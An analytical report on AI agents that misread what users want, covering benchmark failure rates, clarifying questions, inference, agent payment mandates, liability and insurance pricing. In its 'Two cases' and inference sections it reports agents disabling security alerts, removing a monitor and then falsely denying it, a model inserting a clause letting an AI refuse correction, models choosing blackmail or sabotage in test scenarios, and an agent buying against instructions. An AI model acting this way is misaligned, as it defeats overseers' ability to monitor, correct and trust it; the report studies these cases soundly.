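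This limits how much answering the agents' questions could help. To estimate the effect, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result for the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. Success with a missing goal rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. With a missing constraint it rises only from zero to 3.2 per cent, because agents can't benefit from answers to questions they never ask. The estimate assumes complete answers and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, so it may be too high. Pu and colleagues tested real exchanges with a simulated user, and success on their MCP-Atlas tasks rose by 21 to 32 points.

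### Two cases with an uncertain cause

Agents have also exceeded their instructions in real work. In October 2026 OpenAI described two internal coding jobs in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. One agent was told not to send chat messages and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while copying existing code, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but read routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

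On that description, the first case looks like an intent gap. Whoever said not to send messages probably wasn't thinking of security alerts and would have said so if asked. But OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company considers "benign" over-persistence possible, meaning the agents may have pushed too hard to finish their work. OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. Clearer instructions might have prevented a misreading, but they would do much less to stop an agent that was looking for an excuse. The false denial in the second case makes a simple misreading less plausible, although the agent may have misreported its work by mistake.

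### From failure rates to loss rates

A person who wants to know what delegation will cost needs a loss rate. For one kind of task, the expected loss from missed intent is roughly

*L* = *g* × *m* × *c*,

where *g* is the share of tasks with a gap that matters, *m* is the share of those in which the agent gets it wrong, and *c* is the average cost when it does. The benchmarks estimate *m* on tasks that the researchers chose or altered. They say almost nothing about *g*, because the researchers put the gaps there. Suppose an agent gets 30 per cent of such tasks wrong, at an average cost of 200 dollars. If one task in ten has a gap that matters, the expected loss is 6 dollars per task. If one in a thousand does, it is 6 cents.

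Even the estimates of *m* depend on how the researchers selected tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios to make models fail, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and another passed. Pu and colleagues set the mix for MCP-Atlas in advance, so that half of the incomplete tasks were ones that agents had failed in every trial. These are reasonable ways to compare models, but a different selection would have produced a different failure rate.

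None of the four benchmarks estimates the financial cost of a failure, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database can each count as one violation. The proposed Genie coefficient would at least weight failures by the harm they do. Failures may also be more frequent where they cost more. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the permitted scope in 14.4 per cent of runs on issue tracking and similar office work, but in 59.8 per cent on deployment and traffic control, where a mistake can affect every user. If so, multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost would understate the loss.

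Some figures come closer to ordinary use. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in ten thousand, thousands of times lower than the rates in UnderSpecBench. But the monitor checks for misaligned behaviour, and an agent that booked the wrong hotel in good faith would probably not trigger it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the newer model drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that agents are improving, but the rate for either model is unknown.

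Collections of incidents record failures but not how many tasks went well, so they can't show how often agents fail. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws on more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in real use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task, which is different from misunderstanding the task.

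None of these sources measures both how often agents miss intent in everyday work and how much those misses cost. A travel company could measure both by recording every trip its AI agents book over a year, along with each complaint, its cause and the cost of fixing the problem. This would still miss broken constraints that customers never notice.

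## How far better tools narrow the gap

A travel company whose AI agents often misread requests can have them ask more questions, train them to guess better, or give them fuller instructions. It can also limit the loss from each misreading, though this doesn't make misreadings less frequent.

### Asking

An agent should ask when the chance of a misreading, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of interrupting the principal. Suppose the sales manager has two trips booked to the same supplier, and the agent estimates a 5 per cent chance that it has picked the wrong one. Rebooking the wrong trip would cost her 400 dollars, and a question takes 3 dollars' worth of her time. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 400 = 20 dollars, so the agent should ask. It should go ahead only if the chance of a mistake is below 3/400, or 0.75 per cent.

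This assumes that the answer settles the matter and arrives in time. If a question would prevent only half of the misreadings, it is worth 10 dollars, which is still more than it costs. But if the manager may be slow to answer, the cost of asking also includes the risk of losing the last seat.

The agent also has to rely on its own estimate of the chance of trouble. Suppose a visa requirement makes that chance 5 per cent, but the agent hasn't thought of visas and puts it at 0.1 per cent. It calculates an expected loss of 40 cents and buys the ticket. It has applied the rule correctly and still made a bad decision, because the rule works only for doubts that the agent has. That is why Huang and colleagues estimate that answering agents' questions would rescue many AM-Bench runs with a missing goal but very few with a missing constraint.

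Small experiments by Zietsman (2026), an independent software researcher, show how confident a model can be in such a case. Zietsman planted one bug in each of several short programs and had AI models review each program five times, without telling them what the program was supposed to do. Claude found every bug that broke a textbook programming rule. It had more trouble with bugs that broke the conventions of a particular trade. One program swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five reviews Claude stated the swapped figures as the correct rule and approved the code. Four models missed a bug involving a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every run. Zietsman calls the results directional only, because the bugs were chosen to test the hypothesis. Still, a model with high confidence in the wrong rule will put the chance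 of a mistake near zero, so it won't check with its principal.

Checking with a second model sometimes helps. Google's Gemini caught the fuel bug in all five runs, presumably because its training text covered the rule better. But no model's training text covers a convention that only the manager's firm follows.

The travel company could also replace the agent's estimate with its own records. If 2 per cent of past purchases went wrong in ways that no agent foresaw, an agent should confirm every purchase where a mistake would cost more than 3/0.02 = 150 dollars, however confident it is. The agent still has to decide what to ask. If it asks only "Shall I go ahead?", the manager will mention the visa only if something reminds them of it.

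### Inferring

An agent that is good at guessing what its principal wants has less need to ask. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan described what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and revises their probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the robot is unsure of the goal, it can gain by asking or waiting, so the setup determines when it should ask. The human also has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

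A year later, the same researchers and Smitha Milli applied this idea to written rewards, calling it inverse reward design. Their robot treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer writes rewards for crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A robot that follows its reward function literally may walk through the lava, since the function doesn't discourage it, while a cautious robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer wasn't thinking of lava and goes around.

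The same reasoning applies to a manager who asks for "the cheapest flight" and normally flies routes without overnight stops. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she cares only about price and a 70 per cent chance that she would also pay to avoid a night in an airport. She would have written the same words on her usual routes either way, so her instruction doesn't change these probabilities. The agent then finds a flight that saves 60 dollars but has an overnight stop. If she dislikes such stops, this one costs her the equivalent of 150 dollars. The expected value of booking it is

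0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (60 − 150) = −45 dollars,

so the agent should leave it alone or ask, although it is literally the cheapest flight.

This works only if the agent has considered the right possibility. If it hasn't considered that she might refuse to change planes in Chicago, it has no uncertainty about Chicago to act on. Both papers also tested their methods on small grid worlds, where a programmer could list the possible goals, which nobody can do for an agent with a mailbox and a payment card.

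Developers now mostly train language models to interpret requests sensibly, without an explicit list of goals and probabilities. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 still treats instructions as evidence of what people value, and ordinarily as the clearest evidence. A new part of the Spec explains how the model should also use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user is comparing job offers. If the user has said before that predictable hours matter, the model may assume they still do, but it must make the assumption visible and let the user correct it. This is less work for the user than answering a question, because they have to reply only if the assumption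 is wrong.

Such guesses have limits. Mowshowitz notes that context should not override the details of a request, so a history of early flights doesn't entitle the agent to ignore "book me something after lunch". He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the examples will help least in those cases, where a good guess would be most useful.

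A written guideline also helps only if training makes the model follow it in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Doing so would be a golem failure in Schneier and Raghavan's sense, because the agent would be pursuing the right goal by unacceptable means. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

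Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This did about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also improved on a separate audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test had improved the test score without improving held-out audits. So a model can learn reasons that apply in new situations, which an agent needs when its instructions don't cover a case. But nearly everyone shares the unstated rule against blackmail, and the experiments don't show that such training helps an agent guess how one manager feels about Chicago.

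Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw their simplest training fail outside its own test, so the two accounts are compatible. But their successes came from a few kinds of test on older models, while Lindsey wrote seven months later and had newer models to study. A developer shouldn't assume that training has generalized without checking, and checking is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a log may not show what the agent assumed its principal wanted.

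Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes a model adding an unwanted assumption. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 for help with training documents that would make it believable for an AI to accept human correction "even in extreme cases". Claude added an exception that let the AI decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment failed, and Claude explained only when pressed that it had added the clause itself. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it doesn't like, though it may have copied a familiar caveat. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it fits Arbel and Hoffman's finding that models are worse at predicting unusual contract terms than normal ones.

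### Writing more precisely

Armesto and Kolb propose that the agent turn a request into an explicit record before acting on it. They divide the record into four "contracts", which are sets of conditions for the agent to meet rather than agreements between parties. The table applies them to the rebooking request.

| Contract | Conditions for the rebooking | What to do if they are unclear |
|---|---|---|
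| Meaning | Right traveller and booking, arrival before the meeting | Ask |
| Evidence | Current travel policy, seat data less than 15 minutes old | Find a newer or permitted source |
| Method | Check the policy, then search, then hold the fare; release it if approval fails | Simulate, or use an approved tool |
| Authority | Act alone only on a domestic trip, in the same cabin, for at most 200 dollars more | Get approval |

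Each contract has a closure gap, which is the probability that the contract is not specified well enough for the action in question. If the agent is 95 per cent sure it knows which trip the manager means and what she wants done with it, the gap in meaning is 5 per cent. Separating the gaps is useful because they need different remedies.

An action is inside the delegation envelope, and so needs no approval, if the probability that all four contracts are satisfied is at least a threshold, which rises with the severity of a mistake. Armesto and Kolb don't give a formula for the threshold, but the rule for asking supplies one. If a mistake would cost *R* dollars and a question costs *c*, the agent may act alone when the probability is at least

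1 − *c*/*R*.

If asking a question costs 3 dollars, an agent needs to be 90 per cent confident to hold a fare without asking when undoing the hold would cost 30 dollars, and 99.25 per cent confident to buy a ticket that could waste 400 dollars.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure about meaning, 97 per cent about authority, and 99.8 per cent about each of evidence and method. If these uncertainties are independent, the chance that all four contracts are satisfied is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.998 × 0.998, or about 92 per cent. At that level, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket. If a single message settles which trip the manager means and whether she can approve it, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent and the agent may buy the ticket.

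The 200-dollar limit is stricter than this calculation, because a flight that costs 240 dollars more needs approval even if the agent is certain that the manager would agree. Armesto and Kolb also want the agent to ask about increases just under the limit. Their example is designed to show precision, but it doesn't make clear whether the agent may buy a ticket on its own. Their rules allow it to act alone on a cheap domestic rebooking, while their explanation mentions only holding a fare and drafting a notification.

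The main advantage of such a record is that an omission shows up as a blank field. In the sample record, the agent has to ask if the meeting time is missing, and "visa risk" is listed as one of the reasons to seek approval, which reminds an agent that wouldn't have thought of visas. But somebody has to think of each field first, and the sample has no field for the hotel.

Armesto and Kolb haven't tested their framework. They propose an experiment that would compare agents using the contracts with agents given more computing time, and they predict that the contracts will help more when much about a task is unsettled. Zietsman's experiments offer some indirect support. In one, comments in the code accidentally stated the trade conventions that the bugs broke, so Claude could check the code against them. After Zietsman removed those comments, Claude missed one of the five bugs in every run and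 another in one run out of five. Tests written in advance caught all the bugs, although whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were.

Longer records take more time to write, and AI models can also apply them less consistently. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied AI models that judge whether a response breaks a rule. The judges were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a larger set, and for every model the inconsistency grew with the size of the set. For example, one response told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole Model Spec.

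Liao and colleagues found that further training and clearer rules reliably helped AI judges, but asking them to reason in a structured way did not. The study didn't cover agents that book trips, but a company that uses an AI judge to check bookings against a long travel policy should probably have it check the important rules one at a time.

### Limiting the damage

A spending cap limits a loss even if nobody knows what the manager wants, so it protects her against omissions that neither she nor the agent suspects, which the other tools handle poorly. But it limits only spending, so it won't help if the agent leaks her colleagues' passport scans or makes her miss the meeting. The cap also has to cover total spending, because ten purchases of 190 dollars each would stay below a 200-dollar limit per purchase but add up to 1,900 dollars.

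Reversible actions can make it sensible to ask less. Suppose the manager can cancel a ticket for 10 dollars, and she notices nine out of ten misreadings in time. The average cost of a misreading falls from 400 dollars to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 400 = 49 dollars.

With a 5 per cent chance of a misreading, the expected loss is now 2.45 dollars, and asking her costs 3 dollars, so the agent should book first and tell her afterwards.

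But cancelling isn't always possible. US rules have long required airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure, so they may not cover a flight to a meeting that moves from Tuesday to Thursday. The manager also has to notice the mistake, and a ticket can look fine even if the agent broke a rule to get it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which should make such problems easier to spot, but Mowshowitz points out that the Spec now lets users override it.

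A preview shows the manager what the agent is about to do, such as "Thursday, 6.40 a.m., one change in Chicago, 180 dollars more, non-refundable". She may never have thought to mention that she avoids Chicago, but she will recognise the problem when she sees it. A preview can catch a requirement that nobody would have raised, including one she forms only when she sees the price. It can't remind her of anything it leaves out, and flight summaries don't normally include visa requirements.

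People who have to approve too many actions stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If only one request in a hundred is wrong, a manager gets used to clicking "yes". Suppose an agent proposes a hundred actions a day, and she catches 90 per cent of the bad ones when she reviews five a day but only 20 per cent when she reviews all hundred. If the agent sends her only the five it considers riskiest, and these include 80 per cent of the bad ones, she stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of all bad actions, more than three times as many as before, with a twentieth of the interruptions.

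These figures are invented, but a company can measure whether its own approvals are working. Armesto and Kolb suggest recording how many seconds of human attention each authorised action takes, and how often a review changes the outcome or confirms that approval was needed. If reviews almost never do either, the agent is asking too often or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

The manager can consider each approval carefully and still end up with something she doesn't want. She agrees to pay 180 dollars more for the flight, then 140 for the hotel, then 90 for a rental car. Each request is reasonable when it arrives, but she would have suggested a video call if she had seen the 410-dollar total at the start. By the time the agent asks about the hotel, she has already paid for the flight, so refusing would waste the ticket.

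Armesto and Kolb therefore require rules for the whole sequence as well as for each step. In their example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not draft and approve the same payment. For the trip, the agent should present the full plan and its total cost before it does anything irreversible, and a signed mandate could record a limit on the total.

### Whether the tools only move the gap

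A tool can reduce the total loss even if it has blind spots. Armesto and Kolb say that their method relocates ambiguity instead of eliminating it, and other tools have limits too. An agent that asks has to know what to ask about, an agent that infers depends on its assumptions, and a form covers only the fields on it. Still, when a 3-dollar question removes an expected loss of 20 dollars, the manager is 17 dollars better off.

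The tools change what kind of failure is left. Suppose agents misread 50 out of 1,000 requests, 40 over points they could have recognised as doubtful and 10 over points nobody suspected. If asking questions prevents all 40, misreadings fall by 80 per cent, but the share that nobody suspected rises from 20 to 100 per cent. Someone who looks only at the remaining failures might conclude that asking achieved nothing.

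Combining tools helps because one can catch problems that another misses. If questions, inference, a form and a preview each missed 30 per cent of problems independently, less than 1 per cent would get past all four. In practice they would miss many of the same problems. For example, the first three may all miss a rule that the manager has never mentioned, and the preview will catch the problem only if it shows the relevant detail.

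An optimist could argue that inference alone will eventually make the remaining gap negligible for most tasks. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, since people already delegate to human assistants who sometimes misunderstand them. Arbel and Hoffman's models already beat experienced lawyers at predicting contract terms. Suppose one trip in 100 has a gap that matters, the agent gets 2 per cent of those wrong, and an average mistake costs 200 dollars. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.02 × 200, or 4 cents per trip, which the principal can sensibly ignore.

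This is plausible for routine tasks, and the impossibility results don't rule it out, because they set no minimum size for the gap. It is harder to establish that an agent has reached that level. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so developers rely on limited tests and observation of real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them were more likely to heed warnings in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make a model look worse than it is. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so rising scores are good evidence that agents are improving, but they can't establish that the failure rate in everyday work is 2 per cent.

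The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A loss of 4 cents per trip could mean that one trip in 5,000 loses 200 dollars, or that one in 25 million loses a million. The manager can absorb the smaller loss but not the larger one. For a company whose agents book 100 million trips a year, both patterns cost 4 million dollars a year on average, but the first means about 20,000 small complaints and the second means about four customers who have each lost a million dollars.

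## What a signed payment mandate proves

A company that compensates customers for an agent's misreadings needs evidence of what each customer asked for. Payment companies have started to produce unusually exact evidence of this, because banks and shops need to know whether a customer authorized a purchase made by software. Their main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches the text if anyone changes it.

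Suppose a runner tells her shopping agent, "Buy me running shoes for under 150 dollars." She runs on muddy forest paths and means trail shoes, but she doesn't say so. The agent buys road shoes for 140 dollars, and every signature is valid. Wagner and Mushahwar put a similar case to company lawyers in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, asking whether a consumer authorized the purchase of running shoes they would never have chosen.

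### From the request to the signatures

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the current version, 0.2. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate of either type sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase.

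The agent starts by turning the runner's request into open mandates. AP2 has no standard condition for "running shoes", so the agent has to list acceptable products by identifier, often a stock number. It might list six pairs and set a maximum payment of 15,000 cents. The runner sees these conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary program code rather than a language model. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and leaves.

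The agent then fills a basket, and the shop signs the checkout, which lists the product and price. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout (a short code computed from its text), so nobody can attach them to a different basket. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the runner's limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks that the shoes are on her list, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

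| Record | Contents | Signer | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Six acceptable pairs, quantity one, permitted shops | Runner | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | At most 150 dollars, permitted payees | Runner | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Checkout | Road shoes, 140 dollars | Shop | Agent |
| Closed checkout mandate | The checkout and its hash | Agent | Shop |
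| Closed payment mandate | 140 dollars to this shop from one card | Agent | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

Keeping the records separate protects the runner's privacy. A shop that doesn't process its own payments never sees her $150 limit, so it can't raise its price to match. If she is present at the end, she approves the final basket herself. A shop that is unsure whether its product meets her conditions can also ask her to come back and confirm.

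AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the runner once she has approved the conditions. The mandate then proves only that the provider recorded her approval, and the provider has a stake in any dispute about its own agent.

Descriptions from 2025 use different names. AP2 version 0.1 had an "intent mandate" for users who would be absent and a "cart mandate" for users who approved the final basket. Their closest successors are the open and closed checkout mandates, while the payment mandate has kept its name. The old intent mandate could include a product category and a "prompt playback", which stated the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Under version 0.2 the agent must still repeat its understanding to the user, but the standard checkout conditions cover only shops and products. These conditions are more precise, but they may leave out useful evidence, such as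 a playback that read "running shoes for road use", which would have shown where the misunderstanding began.

Precision is difficult, and even the standard contains an error. The payment limit must be a whole number of cents, but the example printed with that rule gives a maximum of 100.50.

### Verifiable Intent and a shared register

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols, and introduced it in March 2026. *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of signed layers. A credential provider signs the first layer, which links the user's identity and card to a key on her device for about a year. The user signs the next layer with that key. It contains either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or conditions for the agent, valid for one to 30 days. If she only set conditions, the agent signs a last layer when it buys something. Half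 of that layer goes to the card network and half to the shop, and it expires after about five minutes.

The conditions can cover permitted shops and products, permitted payees, payment size, total budget, repeat payments, and the link between payment and checkout. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), an independent proposal to extend the system, argues for adding conditions about the outside world, because an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has suspended trading.

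Software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but not product names, brands, colours or sizes, which are only informational. If the runner had said "trail" and the word appeared only in a product description, this check would not have stopped the agent from buying road shoes.

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents the system as a way to know that an agent is doing exactly what we asked. The system helps with that, but its name overstates what it does, because it verifies a specification and not the intent behind it.

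In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, proposed a further layer. Its draft framework describes "Intent Services", through which payment companies could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorized. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, says recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need such a service. Suppose the runner allows her agent 300 dollars for the season, and it spends 140 dollars at one shop and 130 at another. A third shop, selling the agent socks for 40 dollars, can't tell from its own records that the purchase would bring the total to 310. A shared register could show this, and could restore 140 dollars to the budget if she returned the shoes. But it would still contain only what she had authorized, so it too would lack the word "trail".

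### What the signatures settle

If the runner says a thief placed the order, the mandate is strong evidence against her claim. It links the purchase to her approval and to one agent's key. It also shows that the payment was within her limit, that the shoes were on her list, and that nobody changed the basket after the shop signed it.

Mandates also help when an agent breaks a limit that its user did state. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, using account access that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid login and cannot know about the instruction. A shop that required a signed mandate for this particular task would refuse the order.

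The record is exact even on points the runner hasn't considered. Her limit applies to the whole payment, so a $140 pair with $12 delivery would fail the check, although she may have been thinking of the price on the label.

But none of this establishes whether she meant trail shoes. She approved a list of six pairs, all of them road shoes. An experienced runner might have noticed that, but someone who chooses shoes by colour probably wouldn't have. The records can be evidence that she saw the list, but they don't show whether she understood that it had only road shoes.

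Luitel suggests keeping the original request alongside the structured version that the user approves. Investigators could then catch an agent that was asked for trail shoes but listed road shoes. That wouldn't help this runner, because she never said "trail", and "running shoes" describes every pair on the list. Her past purchases might support her story, but they could equally suggest that she already had trail shoes and needed a pair for the road.

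### Who pays for the wrong shoes

In the simplest case, the shop takes the shoes back. If it won't, the runner's position under US law depends partly on how she paid. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, sets out the rules.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. If a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make payments, the law presumes that she authorized the agent's transfers, even those that go beyond what she intended. The runner would therefore have little chance of recovering the 140 dollars from her bank as an unauthorized payment.

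Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cover consumer credit cards, a payment is authorized if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the consumer can also dispute a purchase if she didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. The shop delivered exactly the shoes in its signed checkout, so the runner has a weak argument that they weren't delivered as agreed. She may have a stronger case if she returns them unworn and says she never accepted them. If the card issuer investigates and credits her account, the shop bears the loss in practice.

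Businesses that pay by bank transfer generally have less protection. Under state commercial law, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

The runner could also claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin sees the greatest legal risk here, because no statute settles such disputes and the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The runner's argument is weaker, because road shoes are usable running shoes.

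Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many disputes over agent purchases will depend on what each party can prove. The shop can prove that it filled a valid order, and the agent's provider can prove that the agent stayed within its limits, but the runner can't prove what she meant.

Card networks have begun to write their own rules. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework to 18 April. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid network fines, but customers can still bring claims against it. *Who Pays to Unwind It*, from the newsletter TinyFish, reports that Visa holds cardholders responsible for what their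 agents do, and that none of the existing dispute codes covers an agent that misread its user. An honest buyer with that complaint would therefore have to file it under a code meant for something else.

Later proposals have dealt more with records than with losses. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the records of the companies involved. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss either.

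At an Indian finance conference in October, Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, suggested that a customer who leaves her intent out of a mandate could be responsible for the result (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). If the agent goes outside the mandate, the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay instead. This rule would be easy to apply, because the signed record usually shows whether the agent stayed within the mandate, but it is harder on users than agency law, which expects a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably. Under Kamdar's rule, a provider might owe nothing for the one-hour connection.

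American Express plans to make a similar distinction. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company plans to protect cardholders against mistaken purchases by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* defines an eligible error as a purchase that deviates from the intent the cardholder authenticated. Under the same terms, the company may reject claims that depend on words such as "best". The road shoes were on the runner's approved list, so her claim would probably fail.

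### Losses that refunds already spread

The runner can't prove what she meant, but she may still get her money back, because many shops accept returns without asking why. Suppose agents buy 1,000 pairs of shoes at 140 dollars each, and 50 pairs are the wrong kind because the agents misread the request. Without returns, buyers would spend up to 7,000 dollars on unwanted shoes, or 7 dollars for every pair sold. If the shop takes back the 50 pairs and each return costs it 20 dollars, it can cover the total of 1,000 dollars by adding one dollar to the price of every pair, without investigating what anyone meant.

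The policy also covers people who have changed their minds. If another 50 buyers return shoes they wanted when they ordered them, the cost rises to two dollars a pair. The shop can't separate the two groups, because a buyer who meant trail shoes all along and a buyer who has since seen a nicer pair may have signed identical mandates.

Chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment at the shop's expense, cost more per case. If five buyers keep their shoes and win their disputes, the shop loses 700 dollars, or 70 cents for every pair sold. Goodwin warns that buyers who use agents no longer stop to think before a purchase, and that a buyer who just dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to claim that delivery or acceptance failed. Large merchants may be able to pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power. A merchant with too many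 chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its payment processor.

Card companies already handle many such disputes. Visa processed 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*). Mekkaoui, in *Chargebacks*, describes how card companies increasingly rely on data to decide disputes. In the United States, a merchant can answer a claim of fraud by showing earlier undisputed purchases from the same device. In Europe, strong authentication often settles whether the cardholder made the payment, so the remaining disputes are with genuine customers who received the goods. Issuers then look at evidence such as the customer's past purchases and whether the parcel arrived. This may expose someone who disputes every third order, but it won't show which kind of shoes a first-time complainant wanted.

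Returns limit false claims because the buyer has to give up the shoes. An insurer that paid the runner 140 dollars and let her keep them would probably receive many more false claims from people who said they had meant trail shoes.

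## What would make the gap insurable

To cover misread requests, an insurer has to estimate how often agents misread them, what each mistake costs, and whether the mistakes tend to happen all at once, and then decide which claims to believe.

### How an insurer builds a premium

Suppose a travel company's AI agents make 10,000 bookings a year, and 0.5 per cent of them go against what the traveller wanted, at an average cost of 400 dollars. That makes 50 bad bookings and a loss of 20,000 dollars a year, or 2 dollars per booking. Actuaries call this expected loss per insured unit the pure premium. An insurer that charged only 2 dollars would pay out more in claims than it collected in about half of all years, so it adds a loading for costs, uncertainty and profit.

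The loading for uncertainty depends on how much the yearly total varies. If the errors are independent, the number of bad bookings has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7, so the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 2,800 dollars. In 19 years out of 20, the total will fall between roughly 14,500 and 25,500 dollars.

Now suppose that all the agents run on one model, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an update that makes 20 per cent of bookings fail instead. In such a year 2,000 bookings go wrong and the loss is 800,000 dollars. The expected loss rises to

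0.99 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 800,000 = 27,800 dollars,

and the standard deviation rises to about 78,000.

| Dollars a year | Independent errors | With the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 20,000 | 27,800 |
| Standard deviation | 2,800 | 78,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years | 26,000 | 181,000 |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | 27,000 | 800,000 |

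The last row matters because European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive 199 years out of 200. Premiums cover the expected loss, and investors have to put up the rest in advance. If they want a return of 8 per cent a year, capital costs about 6 cents per booking when errors are independent and 6.18 dollars with the faulty update. Before administrative costs, the rare update raises the premium from 2.06 to 8.96 dollars. Only 78 cents of that increase is expected loss, and the rest is the cost of capital.

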